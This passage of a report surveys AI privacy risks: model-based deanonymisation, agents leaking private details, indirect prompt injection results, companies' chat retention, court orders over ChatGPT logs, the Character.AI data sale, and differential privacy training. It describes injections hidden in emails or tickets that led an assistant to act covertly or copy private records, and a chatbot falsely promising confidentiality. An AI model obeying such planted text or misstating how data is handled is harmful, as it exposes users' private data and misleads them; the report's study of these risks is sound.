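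A larger test worked in the other direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and searching for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The system summarised every profile, shortlisted the 100 most similar accounts, had a model choose among them, and kept only the matches the model was most confident in. With the confidence cut-off set so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the people. An older matching method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

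People who link their accounts in public are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide, so 67% and 45.1% are likely too high for a typical anonymous account. People who write more are also easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users by their film reviews alone. With 90% of their matches correct, they identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

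In these tests every person had a match to find, which is rarely true outside an experiment. The share of answers that are right, called precision, depends on this:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)W)

Here π is the share of people who have a match among the candidates. T is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and F is the share it matches to the wrong account. W is the share of people without a match for whom it names one anyway. Suppose T is 45%, and F and W are both 0.5%. If everyone has a match, precision is about 99%. If only one person in a hundred has a match, precision falls to 47%, so more than half of the matches the system names are wrong.

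A cautious user can raise the cut-off to reduce false matches, but will find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one in 10,000 people had a match, their method would still find at least 9% of those who did, at 90% precision. That estimate is shaky because such precision would require no more than about one false match per million people who have no true match, and they tested only 5,000 such people.

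De-identified records are exposed in the same way. Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists. Lermen and colleagues' agent tried to identify the scientists in 33 interviews that described past research, and apparently identified nine, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. Other conversations released without names may carry the same risk, including the de-identified ChatGPT logs handed over in litigation. But in a study by Nyffenegger and colleagues, which Lermen and colleagues cite, even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

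### Assistants that pass on too much

An assistant that can read someone's mail, calendar and files may leak information even when nobody is trying to extract it. Researchers often judge such leaks by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. By that standard, the assistant might mention Ines's neurology appointment in a message to her daughter, but shouldn't mention it to her pupils' parents.

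Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 AI agents on 117 everyday tasks in a mock workspace that included a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. For each task, they listed what the agent's message had to include and what it had to leave out. On average, the agents leaked something they had to leave out in 67.9% of runs. Counting only the tasks they attempted, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both completed most of the tasks. The open-weight models ranged from 63.6% to 89.3%.

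These rates don't represent everyday use, because Goel and Gurevych searched for tasks that had made other models leak. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. In one run, a user asked for a message to Nora with the remaining items on a to-do list, and Claude sent all twelve, including the vet and the dry cleaner. A human assistant might have done the same. A simple remedy helped, at least in this test. When three of the agents first had to state who the recipient was and what that person should see, their average leakage fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and they completed more tasks.

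Personal details can also appear in a model's written reasoning, which an app may display or log. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) gave six older models prompts containing personal details the models were not supposed to repeat, and asked for those details. The models revealed them in 52.3% of tests, and in 86.3% when asked to reason step by step.

Someone can also cause a leak on purpose through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page that the assistant will read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants tried to make the assistant do something harmful without telling the user, though not always to leak data. Attacks succeeded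 against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, since the attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But 0.5% is one success in 200 attempts, and attackers can easily send more emails. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a different set of attacks and found an average success rate of 19.6%. More capable models weren't reliably safer. GPT-5 failed in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

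To steal data this way, an attacker needs an assistant that can read private data, read material from strangers and send information out. Mireshghallah and Li describe a 2025 case in which a coding assistant could do all three, and a malicious support ticket got it to copy private database records into the ticket. An assistant running on the user's own machine can have the same three abilities.

### Harm from harmless steps

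Uses of information can be acceptable individually but harmful in combination. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) calls this compositional harm and defines it by three conditions. Each step is lawful on its own. Each step is also necessary for the information to reach the point where it does harm. Together, the steps carry information out of the setting where the person shared it, against the norms of that setting, with a real effect on the person.

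Their example is a cancer survivor whose country's law lets her keep her past diagnosis from insurers. She tells a chatbot with its memory switched on that she is afraid the cancer will return. Later she asks it to help with an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but includes regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons. She submits the form, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. Someone reviewing the two systems separately would find a secure chatbot memory that she had chosen to use and insurance software that used only what she had submitted.

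This is a legal argument with no experiments behind it, and KC and colleagues say it is still unclear which combinations do the most harm in practice. The first condition could also be disputed, since a court might decide that using the cancer conversation to fill in an insurance form was already unlawful. Still, Goel and Gurevych's results make the middle step plausible, because assistants often include personal details that don't belong in the message they are writing, and a user in a hurry may not notice.

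### Couldn't people always do this?

A person could make many of the same inferences as a model. A patient reader could work out that the person in Makhlouf and colleagues' example lives in Doha, and Lermen and colleagues say their system relies on the same clues a skilled investigator would use. They argue that AI has changed the cost. If each profile took an hour, one investigator would need about five years of full-time work to profile 10,000 people. At AutoProfiler's price, profiling them would cost $5,900.

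Ines's forum name used to protect her partly because nobody would spend a day finding out who she was. An investigator with limited time needs a reason to pick someone. When each profile costs less than a dollar, an employer, a government or a stalker can search a whole forum first and look for reasons afterwards. Searching more people also produces more mistakes. If the Hacker News agent kept the same error rate over 10,000 accounts, it would name the wrong person for about 740 of them.

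A model can do all of this without having memorised its targets. The people in SynthPAI are invented, so no model could have learned about them from their real lives, yet Llama 3 got most of their traits right. It needed general knowledge, such as what people drink in Doha. Removing all personal data from the training text would leave most of that knowledge in place.

This kind of inference doesn't require a company's servers either. Du and colleagues treat Llama 3 as a model an attacker could run locally. In Lee and colleagues' political test, a Llama model with eight billion weights, small enough for many laptops, generally matched or beat conventional classifiers trained for the task. Lermen and colleagues got their best results with commercial models, so it's less clear how well a model on a laptop could identify the people behind accounts. A commercial provider can at least try to detect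 such use, though Lermen and colleagues doubt this will work, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. If a stranger runs the model at home, no provider sees the requests. Ines can keep her own questions private by running a model on her laptop, but that doesn't stop someone else from using the same model on her forum posts.

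## What happens to a conversation after it is sent?

Ines Varga typed her question about the tremor into a company's chatbot, so the company now has a copy. It can keep that copy for years, even if she never opens the conversation again, and it can let staff read it or train a later model on it. A court can order the company to hand over the conversation, and if the company fails, the conversation may be sold to someone she doesn't know.

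### Six companies' terms

Most of what outsiders know about how companies handle conversations comes from the companies' own privacy policies, which are long and scattered. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a paper from Stanford University, studied the policies of six US companies. The researchers started with each company's main policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to collect the notices that users see when they sign up or change their settings. They collected 28 documents, including six from OpenAI. They labelled the passages by hand, using categories mostly from California's consumer privacy law, a few from EU law, and some that they added to cover AI training. A second member of the team checked each set of labels.

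This method finds only what a company discloses. Amazon's written policies don't mention AI training, for example, and the team counted Amazon as training on chats because of a notice inside its Nova chatbot. Nearly all the companies disclosed some of their practices in a secondary notice or a help page, so a user who reads only the main policy will miss them.

The table shows the terms as of May 2025, or September 2025 for Anthropic, which changed its terms that month. The 30-day period for deleted ChatGPT conversations comes from OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Several companies revised their policies during the study, so the current terms may well differ.

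| Company and chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Way to opt out | How long it keeps chats | Exceptions and additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Yes, going by the notice in the chatbot | None mentioned | Indefinitely | May also use uploaded files |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes | 30 days for users who opt out, otherwise five years | Accepts no users under 18 |
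| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Unclear | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user chooses | Keeps chats that reviewers have read for three years |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | None clear | No limit given | Also trains on posts, photos and captions, but not private messages |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | A limited period | Excludes uploaded files and signed-in users under 18 |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Indefinitely, or up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Keeps deleted chats longer for legal or security reasons |

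It is unclear whether Google offers an opt-out, because the study's table lists one but its text says there is no clear way to opt out. Anthropic used to train only on chats from users who had opted in. The Stanford team describes the new system as training by default with an opt-out, but Anthropic's current notice refers to chats that users have opted into sharing. A Claude user is better off checking the setting in their own account than relying on either description.

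The retention periods are for ordinary chats. All six companies appeared to keep some conversations indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

Defaults matter because few people change a setting whose effects they can't see. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone". Microsoft argues that a wide range of real conversations helps its models understand regional languages and cultural references, which is probably true and explains why companies want the data. But the same companies typically exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer opts in, even though business conversations would presumably improve a model too. Businesses that dislike the terms can take their money elsewhere, while most people using a free chatbot have much less leverage.

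Only Microsoft's documents mentioned removing names, phone numbers, addresses and other identifying details from chats before training. Other companies may do this without disclosing it. Even thorough removal would leave a lot of personal information in the chats, since someone asking about an illness often explains how they got it and who else knows.

The Stanford team concluded that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. The evidence is strongest for Google, which said that it trained on data from users aged 13 to 18 if they opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers inferred it from policies that allowed teenagers to have accounts and made no exception for their data. (The study's table lists Amazon as not allowing accounts for teenagers, so the count may be three.)

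### Who reads the chats

Software handles most conversations without human review, but people read some of them. Google and OpenAI both warn users about this, and Google asks them not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. According to the Stanford team, contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told Business Insider in 2025 that they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats. Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account, but this would do little for Ines if she had written that she teaches piano at the conservatory and can no longer stretch an octave with her left hand, because those details could identify her.

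Some review is for safety. According to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), OpenAI's software flags conversations that may involve dangerous behaviour, and staff can read them. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company may contact the police.

In one case, a ChatGPT user in Palm Beach County, Florida, repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which passed the information to local police. The police identified the woman, found that the man had been sending her anonymous messages, and arrested him in May 2026 on charges of stalking and making electronic threats. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation.

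This case is about the best argument for letting a company read chats, because a company that couldn't read them couldn't have warned anyone. It's hard to know how typical the case is, because OpenAI hasn't said how often it makes such reports. Without that number, and some idea of how many harmless conversations its staff read for each dangerous one, outsiders can't judge whether the warnings justify the loss of privacy.

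Companies also use chats to sell things and to keep people coming back. Meta uses conversations with its chatbot to target advertising, as King and Saade reported. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI offered chatbots that carried personal details from one conversation to the next, and Microsoft and OpenAI turned this on by default. Many users like it because they don't have to repeat themselves, but it gives the company a reason to keep what they said.

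### What deleting and opting out can't undo

Suppose Ines has her conversation in March, the company starts training a new model on the March chats in May, and she opts out in June. Opting out keeps her conversation out of later training, but the May model has already learned from it, and deleting the conversation doesn't change that model's weights. The chance that the model ever repeats a conversation it saw only once is probably small, though.

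Copies outside her account are a more practical problem. If a Google reviewer has read the chat, Google keeps a copy disconnected from her account for three years, so deleting her history would probably not remove it. If she has shared the chat, other people may have saved it. OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, except those it has to keep for legal or security reasons.

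Keeping a chat out of training from the start works better. OpenAI and Google both offer temporary chats, which they don't use for training. In 2025, OpenAI kept these on its servers for 30 days and Google for three. During that time, a court can order the company not to delete them, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission, and other publishers later joined. The publishers wanted to see what ChatGPT had written for its users to show what it did with their work. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025.

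That month Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output it would normally have deleted. When users, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, deleted a conversation that summer, it disappeared from their account, but OpenAI kept a copy in a separate system. OpenAI argued that the order broke its promises to users, but in June a more senior judge, Sidney Stein, told the company to keep preserving the logs, as Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025) reports.

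Wang lifted the requirement in an order of 9 October 2025, and OpenAI says its duty ended on 26 September. Willison (2025) reports two exceptions to the order in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*: the logs OpenAI had already saved would remain accessible, and it had to keep data on any accounts the Times had flagged. Later in October, OpenAI wrote that it was still storing some user data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could open it. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

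The second dispute was over handing conversations to the other side. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. In July 2025 the publishers asked the court for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted.
2. In October OpenAI changed its mind. It proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.
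3. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. She later refused to reconsider.
4. On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld her orders.

(The National Law Review puts the 20 million at 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, which would make about 4 billion in total. Data Privacy and Security Insider says that OpenAI keeps tens of billions, so the percentage may refer to a smaller set.)

OpenAI had picked the 20 million at random from the period between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Most of them presumably have nothing to do with newspapers. Wang included them because OpenAI argues that its copying was fair use, a rule in US law that allows some uses of other people's work without permission. Whether the rule applies depends partly on what ChatGPT does with that work. The publishers would need ordinary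 conversations to check any claim by OpenAI that ChatGPT rarely reproduces articles.

Wang held that users had enough protection because the sample was small compared with the whole, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a court order restricted what the publishers could do with the material. Stein agreed, and added that no authority required her to choose the least intrusive method. She rejected OpenAI's comparison to an earlier wiretap case because those recordings were secret and may have been illegal, whereas ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them.

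Stein's last point could matter well beyond this lawsuit because it applies to nearly everyone who uses a chatbot. Removing identifying details also protects users less than they might expect. Lermen and colleagues' agent apparently identified nine scientists from partly redacted interviews, and a long conversation about someone's life may contain just as many clues. The restrictions on access probably protect users more. OpenAI says its setup prevents the publishers from copying or printing conversations that aren't directly relevant.

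The exemptions were different in the two disputes:

| Customer | Deleted chats kept under the 2025 order | Sample of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team, later renamed Business | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | No |
| Developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models | Yes, unless they had a zero data retention contract | No |

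Under a zero data retention contract, OpenAI doesn't store the customer's prompts or answers, so it had none to preserve. Users of consumer plans, including the paid Pro plan, had no exemption in either dispute.

### How hard did OpenAI resist?

OpenAI fought both orders with objections, a request for reconsideration and an appeal to Stein. It said the publishers' demands invaded the privacy of tens of millions of people. It also had a commercial interest in keeping the logs from companies that were suing it, and outsiders can't easily separate the two motives.

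Wang had doubts about OpenAI's change of position. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, she asked why the company had spent time and money removing personal details from all 20 million conversations if it had never meant to hand them all over.

OpenAI proposed searching the logs itself, which would have exposed far fewer people. But this would have let OpenAI decide what the publishers saw in the lawsuit, and the publishers would have had no way to check for missing conversations. A neutral expert could perhaps have run the search instead.

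Anthropic weakened OpenAI's position by being willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in a separate lawsuit. By OpenAI's account, both Wang and the Times relied on Anthropic's decision, which OpenAI argued set no precedent. A user's privacy can therefore depend on how another chatbot company handled a different case.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing books and news articles. They might therefore contain more copied text than later conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as anonymous and "recently discovered". Wang left the privacy safeguards for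 the two sides to discuss at a confidential meeting, so the public can't tell how well they protect anyone. Together the two orders cover 108 million conversations, close to the 120 million the publishers requested in July 2025.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its logs and training data for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If that's true, it would help explain why the publishers didn't want OpenAI to run the search. The accusation also puts OpenAI in an awkward position with its users, because deleting their chats as promised can look like destroying evidence to someone suing the company. By early November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the court could decide the copyright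 claims without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

Ines asked her question this year, so it isn't in the sample of 20 million. But under the court's reasoning, a similar order could cover her conversation in a future case about something she has never heard of.

### Chats as evidence against the person who wrote them

Unlike the publishers, police officers and lawyers in other cases are interested in particular users. TechSpot reports that The Washington Post counted 12 public court cases in the two years to August 2026 that cited chatbot conversations. The real number is probably higher, since much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

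In one of these cases, a teenager whom the court papers call R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, arguing that their apps had contributed to his social media addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one conversation, he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement, which a defence lawyer might use against him. He settled with three of the companies, and his lawyers dropped the case against Meta because they worried about putting him through a long trial. One of his lawyers said that the messages had made no difference to the outcome, but pointed out that a fifteen-year-old may tell a chatbot things he wouldn't tell a therapist or a parent.

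The law gives some protection to the confidentiality of conversations with lawyers, doctors and therapists, but generally not to conversations with chatbots. If Ines describes her tremor to a neurologist, medical confidentiality applies, but if she describes it to a chatbot and later claims compensation for a hand injury, the other side can ask for the chat and look for signs that the tremor came first.

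Courts and police can demand chats from the company, and the other side in a lawsuit can demand them from the user. Police may also find chats on the user's phone, in which case the company's retention period doesn't matter much.

Governments and police still rarely demand user data from OpenAI. In the second half of 2025, the company disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to such requests, over four times as many as in the second half of 2024. ChatGPT had about 700 million users in August 2025, so that is roughly one account for every nine million users. The newspapers' lawsuit covered data from far more people, though without their names and under the court's restrictions. Most users are therefore much more likely to have their data included in a large civil case than to be the target of a police request, but a police request would usually do them more harm.

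### Accidental publication

Chats can also become public without a court order or theft. Many chatbots let users create a web link to a conversation, usually to show it to a friend or colleague. The ChatGPT conversations that turned up in search engines in 2025 had been shared this way, and OpenAI removed the feature after public complaints. The Stanford team found that Amazon also made shared Nova conversations available to search engines, after removing the user's name.

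Once a conversation is on a public page, it can end up in training data the same way Ines's old phone number did, even if the user had opted out of training by the chatbot's company.

Users can avoid this by not sharing links, but people using DeepSeek in early 2025 could not have prevented the exposure of its chat database, because they had no way to know the company had left it open. Only chats that DeepSeek had never stored were safe from that mistake.

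### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, which runs an app where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and at least seven families had sued it over suicides or mental harm that they blamed on its chatbots. The company put its assets up for sale, including its models and its users' conversations.

The conversations in Character.AI's auction came from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists or doctors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the sale also covered IP addresses, location-related data, and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Character.AI had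 stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in 2025, but it still held accounts and chats from before then.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, Character.AI's privacy policy included the line "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The same policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business was sold. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer.

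Users who asked a character about privacy got a much simpler answer. One character told users that it was "a safe, confidential space" and that nothing would go elsewhere without their permission. A chatbot produces a sentence like that because it is a likely reply to the question. The model has no control over what the company does with the logs, so users had no good reason to trust it on the subject, though some understandably did.

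The US Trustee, a Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser who tells the court which data a company can sell and on what terms. Lucy Thomson was appointed on 18 November.

By then, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company created on 13 November, had made an opening bid of $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of Character.AI's debts. Character.AI chose the bid the next day and asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that the name was commercially sensitive. The judge, Brendan Shannon, approved the bidder on condition that Character.AI name the backer. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

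The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, particularly sensitive chats and those written by minors. They also pointed out that the contract didn't limit what the buyer could do with the data. The buyer wouldn't have to honour users' requests to delete their data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, a release from Oregon's justice department (Duncan, 2026).

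Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US campaign group, told Smalley that a buyer would have to follow the old privacy policy and could change its practices only with users' consent. If she is right, users have more protection than the attorneys general suggest. But a new owner could offer users something in return for agreeing to new terms, and many would probably accept without reading them.

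Smirks and Pangs won the auction. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), Character.AI announced on 2 December that the winning bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a separate licence that covers some of the technology but not the app or anyone's chat history.

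In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies selling user data to a data buyer. It says the chats are being transferred so that users can keep their accounts, characters and conversations. This is a reasonable explanation, since many users would be upset to lose characters they had talked to for years. The company also says the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or any associated data.

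The exclusion gives the attorneys general only part of what they had asked for. An account counts as a child's only if the company knows the user's age, so the account of a thirteen-year-old who claimed to be twenty may be transferred with the adults' accounts. The same may happen to the account of someone who wrote to a "therapist" at sixteen and has since turned eighteen, although the attorneys general had asked the court to protect chats that people wrote as minors. About 19 million US accounts would still change hands.

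The buyer is also getting the models. Character.AI discloses that it trains them on users' interactions, and removing children's chats from the database does not remove whatever the models learned from them. The opinion piece *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the attorneys general asked the court to exclude models trained on the sensitive data too. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made companies destroy models built on data they shouldn't have used. Character.AI has told the buyer that it kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from, which should make it easier to identify the affected models.

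The sale still needs Shannon's approval. He has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026, and Character.AI expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

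## What does differential privacy guarantee, and at what price?

Deleting a record doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, so a developer may want to limit how much the model learns from any single record during training. Differential privacy defines such a limit mathematically. A developer who follows the definition can prove that the limit holds, but the proof covers less than the name suggests, and training this way has so far made models much less capable.

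### The definition

A developer could train the same model twice, once with Ines Varga's old web page in the training data and once without it. Training involves random choices, so each run could end with any one of many sets of weights. Training is differentially private if each possible set is about as likely with her page as without it.

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, write this as an inequality. M is the training procedure, d and d′ are any two datasets that differ by one record, and S is any set of possible results:

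Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) mean a stronger guarantee.

Suppose someone studies the finished model to find out whether the developer used Ines's page. Ignoring δ, the observer's odds after studying the model can be at most e^ε times the odds before. The table shows how far that could raise the observer's belief:

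| ε | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |
| 14 | 99.9999% | 99.99% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. But with an ε of 8, the proof alone no longer rules out an attacker becoming nearly certain whether a record was used.

The same ε gives much better protection against extraction. A blind guess at Ines's phone number has a one in ten million chance of being right. If the developer had trained on her page with an ε of 2, the model's chance of writing the number would be at most about seven in ten million. With an ε of 8, it would be at most about three in ten thousand, which is still low. A guarantee that is too weak to hide that a record was in the training data can still protect a secret that is hard to guess.

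δ allows for the possibility that the limit set by ε fails. Abadi and colleagues recommend keeping it below one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a program that published one randomly chosen record in full could still count as differentially private, because each person's chance of exposure would be small even though every run would expose someone.

The guarantee holds even if the observer has the weights, knows exactly how training worked and controls all the other training records. Nothing anyone does with the finished model can weaken the guarantee, including asking the model a million questions. This makes it particularly useful for open-weight models, because people who download the weights can remove a model's refusals but can't undo how it was trained.

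### How private training works

Abadi and colleagues' method, DP-SGD, changes the ordinary training process. In ordinary training, the software computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight to lower the prediction penalty. DP-SGD adds a limit and some noise:

1. **Sample.** The software picks a random batch of examples, giving every example in the dataset the same small chance of selection.
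2. **Clip.** It computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that is longer than a fixed limit C. If C is 1, it divides a gradient of length 8 by 8 and leaves one of length 0.5 alone.
3. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients, adds a random number to every entry of the total, and divides by the batch size. The random numbers come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
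4. **Update.** It uses the noisy average to adjust the weights, then returns to the first step.
5. **Account.** A program called a privacy accountant tracks the privacy loss over all the steps and computes the final ε for a chosen δ.

An unusual example, such as a page with a phone number on it, can produce a very large gradient. Clipping limits how far that page can move the weights, so the developer knows how much noise is enough to hide it. The model still learns grammar because thousands of examples push the weights in the same direction, and their combined push is much larger than the noise. Random sampling also helps hide Ines's page, since an observer doesn't know which steps, if any, included it.

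The final ε depends partly on how good the accounting is. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 steps, 1% of the data in each batch, a noise multiplier of 4 and a δ of 10⁻⁵. Their accounting method proves an ε of 1.26 for this training run, compared with 9.34 for the best earlier method. For the observer who starts at 50%, this lowers the limit from 99.99% to 78% without any change to the model.

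### What counts as one record?

The inequality protects one record, so the guarantee depends on what the developer counts as a record. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with about a billion weights that it had pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is very roughly two pages of text.

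Google's software packed short documents together into one sequence and split long ones across several. Ines's page would probably fit into a single sequence, but a long court judgment about her would not. (The δ is about one in nine billion, and the 13 trillion tokens of training data would make about 13 billion sequences. It is therefore around the limit that Abadi and colleagues recommend, not comfortably below it.)

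Some documents also appeared more than once. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For k records together, the standard group bound replaces ε with kε and δ with k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. For seven copies:

- ε = 7 × 2 = 14
- δ = 7 × e¹² × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 8,000

With an ε of 14, the proof would allow the model to write Ines's number in up to about 12% of attempts. If a dozen business directories had copied her page, the formula would give an ε of 24 and a δ above 1, which guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and most of Google's sources contributed documents fewer than three times. Two copies give an ε of 4, which still protects a phone number well.

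Facts that many people repeat have the same problem. Suppose 200 pupils and parents mention online that Ines has a tremor. Removing any one of those posts leaves 199, so the model could learn about the tremor with or without it, and the definition is satisfied. DP-SGD cannot distinguish widespread gossip like this from common knowledge. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in one sequence but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

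Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better where the data clearly belongs to particular users. A company could do this with chats by treating everything from one account as a single record. This is much harder with web text, because nobody has a reliable list of which pages mention Ines. Even protecting each user wouldn't cover what other people write about her, since those posts belong to their records.

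### What VaultGemma cost

Google trained VaultGemma for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of its AI chips, with an average of 517,989 sequences per batch. This amounts to about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the training data.

The batches had to be so large because of the noise. DP-SGD adds a random number to the gradient for each of the model's billion weights. At VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614, the total noise in each step was about 19,000 times as long as the longest gradient allowed for one sequence, so only patterns that recur across a great many sequences can stand out. Sinha and McKenna therefore advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without differential privacy.

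*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows mathematically that the noise added for privacy grows as a network gets wider, while clipping stops the useful signal from growing with it. The paper also gives a way to find good training settings on a small model and transfer them to a larger one. This saves a lot of trial and error but doesn't remove the noise, and the experiments only covered models up to GPT-2.

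The resulting model is weak for its size. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder school science (ARC-Challenge) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| Easier school science (ARC-Easy) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
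| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | No score |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | About 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes the gap as roughly five years of progress. Performance drops most on trivia, which makes sense because many trivia answers appear only rarely in the training data. The noise that hides personal details such as a phone number also hides other rare information, such as the name of a minor composer.

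In return, VaultGemma memorised nothing that Google could detect. Sinha and colleagues ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages, counting both exact matches and continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. VaultGemma had no matches of either kind, while all the ordinary Gemma models had some. This suggests a true rate below about three in a million for passages like these. The test would miss a memorised phone number in otherwise new text, but the mathematical guarantee covers that case if the number was in only one training sequence.

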